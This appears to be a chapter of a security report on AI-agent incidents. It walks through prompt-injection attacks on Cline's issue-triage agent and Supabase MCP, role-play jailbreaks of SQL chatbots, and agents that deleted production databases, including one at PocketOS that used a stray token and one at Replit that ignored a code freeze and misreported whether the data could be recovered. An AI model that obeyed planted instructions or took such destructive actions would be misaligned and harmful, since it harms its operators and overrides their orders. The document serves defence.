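A project that keeps credentials out of its files can still have them stolen from the machine that publishes its software. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's workflow files referred to the token only by name, as the secrets rule requires, and GitHub supplied the value to the jobs that published releases. The thief probably reached those jobs through an AI agent that sorted the project's incoming issues.

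### Build runners and their secrets

To release a package, a team installs the project's dependencies, runs the tests, builds the package and uploads it. Many teams automate this with GitHub Actions. A file called a workflow lists the steps and the event that starts them, such as a new commit, a new issue or a set time each night. A computer called a build runner carries out the steps, and it is often a virtual machine that exists for a single job.

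The runner needs secrets because nobody is there to log in. npm accepts a new version only from someone with the right to publish the package, so the runner must prove it has that right. Traditionally, it does so with a token that the project's owners save in GitHub's settings and GitHub passes to the job. Each job also gets a short-lived token for working with the repository. According to adnanthekhan's *Copilot or Coconspirator*, GitHub separates workflows that run on an outsider's copy of a public project from privileged ones, which run in the project itself and can access its secrets. Cline's issue workflow ran in the project itself.

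### From an issue title to the release job

Cline added that workflow on 21 December 2025, according to the company's account of the incident, Saoud Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026). Whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue, the workflow started Claude to analyse it, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt, much as LangChain's calculator pasted in a user's question.

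Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days and later described it in *Clinejection*, on his site adnanthekhan. He tested a copy of the repository with an issue title that told Claude to install a package before continuing, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in every attempt. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect the commands before they ran.

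An attacker who got this far had little to steal. The job could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code, and Khan found only one secret directly exposed, Cline's Anthropic API key. The runner was also temporary. But GitHub keeps a cache that outlasts each runner, where workflows can store downloaded dependencies to save time. Cline's issue workflow didn't need this cache but could write to it, and the nightly release workflow used the same one.

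Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, but since November 2025 GitHub has removed old entries as soon as a project's cache exceeds 10 GB, rather than only every 24 hours. An attacker could therefore fill the cache until GitHub removed the genuine dependencies, then save altered ones under the same names. The nightly job would restore those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

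The tokens in that job were for test releases, but they could also publish ordinary releases. Cline used the same npm package for both, and the two stores that distribute its editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie tokens to a publisher rather than to a single extension.

| Step | External data | Sink | Authority | Change that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting issues | The issue's title | Claude's shell tool | Write access to the shared cache, and the Anthropic key | No shell tool for this job |
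| Nightly release | Altered dependencies from the cache | The release job, which runs them | Publishing tokens for npm and both extension stores | No cache in release jobs |
| Installing the unauthorised version | The package's install script | npm, which runs the script | The developer's own access to the machine | Cancelling the stolen npm token before anyone used it |

Publishing the package needed no sink of its own, because the npm registry stores packages without running them. The token was enough.

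Part of this reconstruction is inference. Rizwan explains how the attack could have worked but doesn't identify the issue that started it. Khan saw unusual failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, and concluded that someone had altered the cache. He called the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the attacker used it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the theft happened this way, but neither account establishes that.

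### The token that Cline forgot to cancel

Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and started replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the extension stores, but on npm it deleted the wrong token. Cline checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one.

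The next day an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token. Cline had not checked the exposed token directly, for instance by trying to use it. Rizwan says Cline now requires a direct check after every rotation.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and one added line, which made npm also install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, according to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). Cline also revoked the token. The editor extensions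 were unaffected.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that developers and automated systems downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times in those eight hours. That is close to normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days ending on 17 February, or about 4,650 per eight hours. The attack may have affected fewer than 4,000 machines, since one machine can download a package repeatedly. Microsoft saw only a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

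Likhith, of the security company StepSecurity, considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without permission because it can run commands, read credentials and keep working in the background after a restart. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, replies that the added line didn't start the background service. He judges the impact low and compares the attack to a prank. His assessment fits the package people received, but the install script ran with the developer's access to the machine, so the attacker could have used the same line to run a program that stole passwords.

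StepSecurity flagged Cline's version 2.3.0 release after 14 minutes. Earlier versions were published from GitHub Actions with provenance, a signed record that links a package to its source code and the job that built it. Version 2.3.0 was published from an ordinary npm account without this record. npm still accepted it, and anyone who installed Cline in the next few hours could receive it.

### Nx, where the code came before the prompt

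Six months earlier, attackers had also stolen a publishing token from Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. The theft involved no AI, but the malicious Nx packages then used AI tools already on developers' machines. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, called the attack one of the first documented of its kind.

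The Nx team had added a workflow on 21 August 2025 to check the titles of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. GitHub inserted each title into a shell command. If someone had called a pull request `$(date)`, the command would have looked like this:

```bash
echo "Checking title: $(date)"
```

The shell treats `$(date)` as a command to run the `date` program, so it prints the current date and time instead of the title. A title could contain other commands too. The usual fix is to pass the title in an environment variable, because the shell prints a variable's value without running commands inside it. This would not have fixed Cline's prompt, because a model receives the title as text either way.

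A post on X from Khan's account pointed out the flaw that evening. The Nx team removed the workflow from the project's main branch the next day, but older branches, which are parallel versions of the code, still contained it. According to the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)*, the attacker used one of those branches on 24 August.

The Nx team had thought the title-checking job could do little harm because it had no npm token, but it did have a GitHub token with permission to change the repository. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's post-mortem for the team, explains that GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left existing ones, including Nx, unchanged. The attacker used the GitHub token to start the publishing workflow with an altered script that sent out the npm token.

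On 26 August the attacker used the stolen token to publish malicious versions of Nx and several related packages. An install script searched each victim's computer for credentials and other sensitive data, then posted what it found in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. npm removed the malicious versions of the main package after about four hours. During that time, some people got a malicious version just by opening their editor, because an Nx extension installed the latest release of Nx to check its version number.

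For part of the search, the script ran coding tools such as Claude and Gemini with a prompt to list the locations of text and configuration files, but not their contents. The maintainers think the script then read files from that list. A model that saw only this prompt would have had little reason to refuse, because developers often ask agents to find configuration files.

In the attack Khan described, planted text gets a model to run code. On the Nx victims' machines, malicious code was already running with the developer's access before it prompted a model. That code could have searched the disk itself, so a refusal from the model would have made the search less thorough but left the attacker's access intact. Developers could limit the loss mainly by keeping fewer readable credentials on their machines, as Strumpflohner advises.

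### Separating outsiders' text from releases

Other companies that build AI tools had similar weaknesses. In August 2026, researchers disclosed that attackers could use issues from accounts without any privileges to reach runner secrets in the repositories of three AI vendors.

Microsoft advises developers to treat an AI workflow that reads outsiders' text as high-risk if it can also reach secrets, read files or communicate externally. Keeping secrets out of such jobs prevents direct theft, but the agent still needs a credential to use its model, usually an API key. A credential proxy could hold that key outside the agent's reach. Cline's issue job contained no publishing token, so keeping secrets out of it would not have been enough to protect Cline's releases. Rizwan compares Cline's AI issue workflows to giving every GitHub user access to a shell. Cline has since removed them and says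 any replacement will be read-only and have no shell.

Cline also stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials, as Khan had recommended. Khan argued that the integrity of a release matters more than a few minutes of build time. Without a cache, the runner downloads its dependencies again, and one of them could be malicious. Separate caches would not have protected Nx, because the attacker started the publishing workflow directly.

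A read-only GitHub token would have stopped the Nx attacker from starting that workflow. In Cline's case, the issue job already had only read access to the code, but the attacker got around that limit through the cache. Read access can also be enough for a leak. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) described the GitLost attack, in which an outsider planted instructions in a public issue. The agent that read the issue could also read an organisation's private repositories and post public comments, so it could copy private material into a comment without changing any code.

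Both Cline and Nx have since replaced their long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which a maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives the job a signed statement of its identity, and npm checks the statement against the maintainer's settings before it accepts the package. This kind of identity check is called OpenID Connect, or OIDC. As with the managed identities that Microsoft recommends, nobody has to store a credential. *Security model and considerations*, from the Python package registry PyPI, adds that a thief has little time to use a stolen credential.

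Maintainers also have to disable the old tokens. Plate found that Cline had set up trusted publishing before the attack but apparently hadn't turned off publishing by token, so the thief could still publish with one. npm recommends turning on a setting that rejects traditional tokens once trusted publishing works. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted configuration per package, which gave some maintainers a reason to keep a token. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), packages can now have several, for example for stable and test releases. npm accepts a release that matches any of them, so maintainers have to secure every workflow they've configured as trusted.

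GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) promised that trusted publishing would use credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, disproved this on 11 May 2026. According to *CVE-2026-45321* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the attacker got in through a workflow that handled outsiders' pull requests, altered the shared cache and took a short-lived credential from the release runner's memory. In about six minutes, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Linsley (2026), in *Postmortem*, reported that nobody had stolen an npm token. A change of publishing account had exposed the false Cline release, but the malicious TanStack packages came from the project's usual publisher.

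Nx now requires a person to approve each release with two-factor authentication. This can stop an attacker from starting a release unnoticed. It helps less if the attacker alters the cache and waits for a genuine release, because the person approving it may see no sign that the runner will restore the attacker's files.

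## Supabase and the instructions hidden in a support ticket

Any customer can write a support ticket, and, as with a GitHub issue, the agent that reads it often has access that the writer lacks. In mid-2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, used an invented support system to show how a ticket could make a developer's coding agent copy secrets out of a Supabase database and give them to the customer. In its response that September, Supabase said there had been no reported case of a customer suffering a leak through MCP.

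### From the ticket to the private table and back

The support system kept customers' messages in a table called `support_messages` and tokens for other services in a private table called `integration_tokens`. According to Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks*, row-level security limited what customers and support staff could see. This is a feature of PostgreSQL, the database software that Supabase uses, and it attaches a condition to a table. For example:

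```sql
CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON tickets
  FOR SELECT USING (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

In Supabase, `auth.uid()` returns the ID of the signed-in user. Under this policy, a customer who requests every ticket gets only their own.

The developer's agent, Cursor, used Supabase's MCP server with the `service_role` rather than a customer's access. Row-level security doesn't apply to this privileged account. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes General Analysis on what could happen next.

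A customer submits a support message addressed to Cursor's model, asking it to read `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The text sits in the database and has no effect until a developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor then runs a query that returns the planted message with the rest. If the model takes the message for part of its task, it queries `integration_tokens` and inserts the contents into `support_messages` as a reply in the same ticket. The customer then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

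The database works as designed throughout this attack. The customer is allowed to write a message and read the replies, and the `service_role` is allowed to read the tokens and post a reply.

### Supabase's response

Supabase objected in its reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), that MCP does not bypass row-level security, although a server may run with higher privileges, as this one did. That is accurate, but row-level security would not have helped the company in the demonstration, because no policy applied to the agent's connection.

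The post's author at first wanted to dispute the whole setup, but then accepted that many people who build software with AI work directly on their production database and have no security team to stop them.

Supabase had already tried to make the model ignore planted instructions. Its server wrapped query results in a warning not to follow any commands inside them, and its programmers tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to fool. They also experimented with using a model to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". It suggested that companies running their own models consider CaMeL. It also announced plans for access tokens limited to particular tools and data, and for a production mode that would block riskier actions.

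At that time Supabase did not host an MCP server. By July 2026 it did, and the setup instructions in its code repository began by recommending that developers read its security advice. The basic configuration in those instructions contains little more than the server's address, so developers still have to turn on read-only mode themselves.

### Why a query engine is a sink

A database's query engine interprets a string as SQL and runs it with the permissions of the account that sent it, so it is a sink in the same way as eval. SQL is narrower than Python, but a query can read, change or delete anything the account can. PostgreSQL even has a statement that starts a program on the database's computer, if the account has enough privileges.

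Programmers have a reliable defence against the older form of SQL injection, in which an application pastes a user's text into a query. Here are an unsafe search for tickets by city and its repair:

```python
db.execute("SELECT id FROM tickets WHERE city = '" + city + "'")
db.execute("SELECT id FROM tickets WHERE city = %s", [city])
```

If `city` is `' OR 'a' = 'a`, the first line returns every ticket, just as a similar value matched every hotel in Semantic Kernel's filter. The second line is a parameterised query. The programmer fixes the query's structure in advance and supplies the city separately, so the database only compares that value with the cities in the table.

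An agent with a tool like `execute_sql` does something closer to this:

```python
db.execute(model_output)
```

Parameterised queries don't help here because the model writes the whole query rather than filling in values in a fixed one. Filters that look for suspicious values don't help either, since a query that reads `integration_tokens` is ordinary SQL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue more generally that the model usually passes an attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the flaw itself.

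Parameterised queries become useful again if a programmer writes them and the model may only fill in the values. A tool called `list_tickets` that accepts a status and a date could not have read the tokens, whatever instructions the ticket contained. But somebody has to predict what the agent will need. A developer tracking down an unfamiliar bug often can't, which is why so many agents have an open-ended query tool.

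### How chatbots write harmful SQL

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, studied this problem in chatbots that answer questions from a database. They built a small job website whose chatbot used LangChain to turn questions into SQL, and gave the chatbot's database account every permission, so the model was the only safeguard. They ran each attack 20 times, at first with GPT-3.5.

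With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot deleted a table, changed records and listed all users' details every time the researchers asked. They then added rules to the prompt. One was to run only queries that read data. A direct request to delete the users table then failed, but the deletion succeeded when they told the model to act as a database assistant that could run anything. Another rule limited answers to the records of the person asking, but an attacker could get around it by claiming to be someone else. Both attacks succeeded every time.

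Other attacks used instructions hidden in a job advertisement, much as the Supabase demonstration used instructions hidden in a support ticket. One was meant to make the chatbot say that there were no jobs. It always worked on a chatbot that ran one query per question, and worked 60% of the time on an agent that could run several. A more elaborate attack made the agent replace another user's email address with the attacker's and then answer the original question as if nothing had happened. The attacker could then take over the account by resetting its password. This attack worked on the agent in every trial, but it didn't work on the simpler chatbot because it required more than one query.

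The researchers repeated the attacks on six more models. Two were too unreliable to run the agent. The rest, including GPT-4, were vulnerable to every attack, although the email attack did not fully succeed on PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which mentioned it in the answer or repeated the change endlessly.

To test existing software, the researchers installed five open-source applications on their own machines and hired two security analysts, who had up to three hours for each application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of application, model and attack. A small model the researchers had trained to write malicious prompts succeeded in 11.

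Some applications had code that made certain attacks impossible. Dataherald blocked any query that changed data, and Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, so planted text could not trigger another. These limits did not depend on the model, unlike the rules in the job website's prompt.

All the models in the study were designed in 2023 or earlier, and the prompts were simple. Newer models would probably resist more of these attacks, as some did in the TicketOracle experiment. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *Words Become SQL* that public reports of customer databases deleted in this way remain rare, and suggested limited disclosure and the novelty of such systems as reasons. The study is therefore better evidence of how an unprotected database can fail than of how often this happens.

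The researchers' defences included a filter that allows only read queries and a second model that checks query results for planted instructions before they reach the chatbot. The second model caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. But most of the malicious prompts were machine-written variations on the researchers' own, so the test is weak evidence of how well the model would catch new kinds of attack.

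### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) had warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out.

The support system fits this description. The ticket was untrusted content, the tokens were private data, and the reply was the way to send that data out. Willison pointed out that such attacks usually depend on a user having combined several MCP servers, whereas Supabase's server supplied all three elements by itself. The agent wrote the reply as a row in its own company's database, and the support website showed that row to the customer. This route was easy to overlook because the agent never contacted an outside address.

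Supabase's post restates the trifecta as a language model, autonomous tool calls and access to private data. That version describes almost any agent connected to a private database. It also leaves out untrusted content and a way to send data out, so it is less useful to developers deciding what to remove.

In October 2025 Meta proposed a similar test, the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these things within one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the developer should provide another reliable check.

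Cursor had all three in the demonstration, so Meta's rule would have required someone to check its actions. Supabase says that Cursor and most similar programs ask for approval before each tool call. A developer who had asked for a list of tickets would have good reason to refuse a query on `integration_tokens`. But Supabase warns that people tire of approving calls and that part of a long call may be off the screen.

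Meta's rule covers more than the trifecta because it includes an agent's ability to make changes as well as its ability to communicate. In the email attack on the job website, the attacker only needed the agent to change one record, and no private data had to leave the database.

Neither test guarantees safety. An agent that reads outsiders' text and can edit a public product catalogue has only two of Meta's properties, but a planted instruction could still make it ruin the catalogue. An agent can also do damage without any planted text, as in the accidental deletion at PocketOS.

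### Read-only mode

Read-only access would have stopped the agent from posting the reply. According to Willison, Supabase's documentation already recommended it. Supabase's read-only mode also disables tools that could make changes by other means, such as applying a migration or deploying a function.

How a server enforces read-only access matters a great deal. Anthropic published a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, meant as an example for other developers, that promised to run only queries that read data. It put each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of statements during which PostgreSQL refuses changes:

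```
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY
   the model's query
ROLLBACK
```

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how this failed. The server accepted several semicolon-separated statements in one query, and one of them could end the transaction early. PostgreSQL then ran the rest with the account's normal permissions, so anyone who influenced the model could delete tables if the account had permission to.

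An account without write permission would have prevented this, because ending a transaction doesn't give an account new permissions. But the server reused connections, so even from such an account, a query could change a setting that affected the next user. Datadog's researchers showed that an attacker could cut the time limit for queries to one millisecond, which made slower queries fail until the server replaced the connection. Their patch made PostgreSQL accept only one statement per query and closed the connection after each call.

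A researcher had reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release, and Datadog independently reported it the following April. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but didn't publish the fix on npm. In August the vulnerable package still had about 21,000 downloads a week. The code editor company Zed had released a fixed copy in April, within a day of receiving the patch.

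On 9 September 2026, Amazon disclosed the same kind of mistake in another server. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a flaw in the read-only check of a PostgreSQL server from AWS Labs. If the customer managed the computer hosting the database, text planted in content that the server processed could get past the check and run operating system commands on that computer. In a related notice, AWS (2026) called a database account with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives. Supabase's read-only mode already works this way.

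Read-only access, even when properly enforced, exposes everything the account can read. In the support system that would include the tokens, and a stolen token may allow changes in some other service. Read-only mode only stops the agent from leaking the tokens by writing them to the database. A coding agent usually has other tools, and could put the tokens in a web request, a public comment or a file that the developer later commits. Some accounts can also read files on the computer that runs the database. Forkast, reporting on a flaw in a server called Postgres MCP Pro, advises developers to use an account without that permission.

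### Row-level security and restricted roles

Row-level security works well for a chatbot that serves one customer at a time. If the chatbot connects to the database as the signed-in customer, that customer can't get another customer's data by claiming to be them, because the policy takes the customer's ID from the login, not the conversation. The chatbot can still follow a planted instruction, but it can only reach the signed-in customer's rows.

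This fills a gap that the earlier version of the prompt-to-SQL study found. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Castro and colleagues (2023) gave the chatbot a read-only account. This blocked attacks that changed data, but attacks that read other users' records still worked because the account could read whole tables. The researchers solved this by rewriting each query to search only the current user's rows. Row-level security has a similar effect inside the database, where a mistake in the rewriting program can't undo it.

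A developer who wants an overview of all tickets can't connect as a single customer. Using the `service_role` gets around that problem by removing the policies altogether. A better solution is a separate role, PostgreSQL's term for an account and its permissions, that can read only what the job requires:

```sql
CREATE ROLE ticket_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, subject, status) ON tickets TO ticket_reader;
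```

This role can read three columns of one table. A customer could still write an instruction in the subject line, and the model might follow it, but a query on `integration_tokens` would fail. Of the controls that work on a live database, this restriction would have protected the tokens most directly, because the agent could not have read them.

Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends giving each agent its own identity, so one that sorts tickets doesn't inherit the permissions of one that prepares invoices. But someone has to create each role and update it when the work changes, and a developer in a hurry may go back to using the privileged key. Narrow roles also don't help much with designing new tables or testing a migration, because that work needs broad permissions.

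### Development copies with masked data

For such work, developers can give the agent full control of a development copy with invented records. If the agent deletes a table, they can restore it. Supabase also suggests using copies of real data with the identifying details masked.

Masking a copy of the database takes more than replacing names and email addresses. The messages may still contain phone numbers or passwords that customers wrote, along with any planted instructions, which the agent will read just as it would in the original. A live token in `integration_tokens` is as dangerous in the copy as in the original, because it gives access to the same outside service. The developer has to replace the tokens with dummies and either remove the free text or write new messages. The copy also needs its own login, because an agent that holds the production key can still connect to the live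 database.

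## PocketOS and the database deleted without an attacker

Read-only mode and restricted roles limit what an agent can do through database queries. In April 2026 a coding agent destroyed the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. It did so by telling the hosting company, Railway, to delete the disk that held the data, which took no database query. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and no attacker had planted an instruction to do so.

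### One call to Railway

The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, calls Anthropic's flagship model in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April, while doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, it came across a credential mismatch. Crane doesn't explain the mismatch, but the term usually means a program has presented a password or key that another system doesn't accept. The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk.

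It needed a token for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line program could add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service. The agent put the token into a request to Railway's API, which lets programs manage what a customer hosts there. The request contained one operation, `volumeDelete`, and the ID of one volume. The token was valid, so Railway immediately deleted the volume and the backups attached to it, which Crane says took nine seconds.

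The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Some retellings misidentify the token. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. The error matters because Crane and Railway disagree about how much a customer could have restricted a Railway token's permissions, and Amazon's permission system is irrelevant to that dispute.

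### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything, and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He said a token could cover an account, a workspace or a project, and that a project token could be limited to a single environment, such as staging. Users could also grant third-party apps individual permissions. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

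Crane and Abdelwahab may both be partly right. Abdelwahab describes limits on where a stored token works, while Crane also complained about what a token can do there. A token that worked only in staging could not have deleted a production volume. But Crane wanted to manage domains, presumably including those of the live service, so he would have needed a token that worked in production. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that Crane could have let such a token change domains but not delete volumes.

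They also described the backups differently. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab replied that the API call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. He didn't say which copy Railway used to recover the data.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. On 27 April he announced that the data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all of it back. Crane's first post, which many people read as an account of permanent loss, was out of date within days, though his customers had worked through a weekend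 without their records.

### How the three rules apply

The rule against hardcoding secrets usually protects against strangers who read the code. Here Crane's own agent read the token and no stranger saw it, so the file didn't have to leave his computer for the token to do harm. Berkeley Lab's version of the rule fits this case best because it bars long-lived keys and production tokens from any environment the agent can reach.

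The agent's token worked in both staging and production, although its task was in staging and an instruction to stay away from production would have seemed easy to follow. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent got from a staging task to the ID of a production volume. The database controls that would have protected Supabase's tokens would not have helped here, because denying a PostgreSQL account permission to delete tables doesn't prevent the hosting company from removing the disk they are stored on.

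The rule against evaluating external data did not apply to this deletion. The agent wrote the request itself, the stored token authorized it, and Railway's API carried it out. There were no planted instructions for a filter to block.

### The written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and he called its reply a confession. The agent quoted an instruction never to guess and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule that began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for commands the user explicitly requests. Crane concluded that the agent had known its safety rules and broken every one.

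The reply is good evidence that the rules were in the model's context, the text available to it when it writes. Crane says the quotations are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, and a model is unlikely to have made up matching text by chance. But the quoted rule covers Git, and deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a Git command, so the agent didn't literally break that rule. In its reply, the agent applies the rule anyway, calling the deletion far worse than a force push, a Git command that overwrites shared history. A sensible programmer would make that comparison before acting, but the reply doesn't show that the model did.

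The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The model wrote it after the conversation already included the deletion and the user's question about what had gone wrong. A remorseful account of guessing and carelessness is a likely answer to such a question, whether or not it describes what produced the tool call. Someone with the log of tool calls could check parts of the reply, such as the statement that the agent hadn't read Railway's documentation, but couldn't confirm what the agent "guessed". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot.

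Such statements can be wrong. In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build apps by describing them and then host them, deleted a customer's data and told him he couldn't restore it. He recovered it by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

### Three other deletions

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He had declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change the system. SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters and still deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies. PocketOS's agent had a general rule about Git, whereas Lemkin had given his agent a direct order about the system it was working on. Replit had no mechanism to enforce that order. It also used one database for both development and the live app, which Lemkin hadn't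 realised. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration, although the data was real. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that development and live databases would be separated automatically.

At DataTalks.Club, which runs free data courses, a person was watching when the production database was deleted. Founder Alexey Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, and `terraform destroy` removes everything recorded there. In February 2026 Grigorev was working on a new computer and had left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began to build them all again. He stopped it and asked Claude Code to delete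 only the duplicates.

Meanwhile Grigorev copied an archive from the old computer and told Claude about it. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the one for the live course platform. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish the job, and Grigorev let it run. Terraform read the state file correctly, but the file now described production, so the command deleted the database, its snapshots (saved copies), the network and the servers.

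The deletion reported in July 2026 came from a command that seemed only to compare database structures. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live Supabase database and let it repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which finds the differences between two versions of a structure. Prisma may do this by replaying old migrations in a disposable "shadow" database, and the agent gave it the live database's address to use as the shadow database.

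*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Will Madden, 2026), on Prisma's site, explains that Prisma empties a shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma therefore wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of migrations. Two tables missing from those migrations disappeared. The command contained no word like "delete" or "drop", so a developer glancing at it, or a filter looking for such words, could easily have let it through.

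The evidence for this case is thin. *Incident 1676* (2026), from the AI Incident Database's public collection of reports about AI failures, relies on one developer's account on Reddit. The deleted database belonged to a personal project, and the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

### Model error, permissions or provider design

Each agent made a mistake that a careful person could have avoided. If the model is the main problem, the remedy is a better model or better instructions, but Crane objects that he was already using the best model on sale, with explicit safety rules in the project. The accidents also involve several products. In *Critical Bug Report*, an unverified post on Google's developer forum, a user says that Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a Supabase database while trying to reset an administrator's password.

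Nobody has a count of the agent sessions with access to production, or of the databases deleted in them, since most people who lose a database don't write about it. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a rate for such accidents or say whether newer models cause fewer. Four deletions would be alarming in 10,000 sessions but a very good record in 100 million. The developer in the Opus 5 case complained that weaker models had worked on the same project without wiping anything, but one project isn't enough evidence that stronger models are more dangerous. According to Madden, people also deleted their own databases with Prisma's reset command before agents did.

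Grigorev blames the process that let Claude reach production at all, not the model. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that Claude had advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. He refused because sharing it would save $5 to $10 a month, by his earlier estimate. PocketOS's process could be faulted for the same reason, since its agent needed access only to staging but found a token for the whole account.

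Others put more of the blame on the companies whose systems carried out the commands. Madden calls these accidents tool failures because database tools have long relied on users to know which commands are dangerous. He has a product to promote, since Prisma's latest version removes the reset command and the shadow database. Crane has an interest in blaming Railway and Cursor, and Railway has an interest in pointing to the token its customer chose. But Railway's conduct supports part of Crane's case. Its dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, while its API deleted volumes immediately, and Railway changed the API within days.

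These explanations are compatible. The deletion at PocketOS required a bad decision by the agent, a token with too much access, and an API that acted immediately. Changing any of them would have prevented the loss or made it easy to undo. Restricting the token is more reliable than improving the model, because a better model only makes a bad decision less likely, while a token that doesn't work in production keeps that decision from doing harm there.

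The table compares how three controls would probably have worked in each case.

| Deletion | Agent has access to development only | Provider delays deleting disks and servers | A person approves the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Prevents it | Data stays recoverable | Probably prevents it, if the request names the production volume |
| Replit | Prevents it | Little help, because the agent deleted records inside the database | Probably prevents it, since Lemkin had ordered a freeze |
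| DataTalks.Club | Prevents it | Data stays recoverable | Failed, because Grigorev saw the command and let it run |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prevents it | Little help, because Prisma deleted tables inside the database | Doubtful, because the command looked like a comparison |

### Limiting what a token can reach

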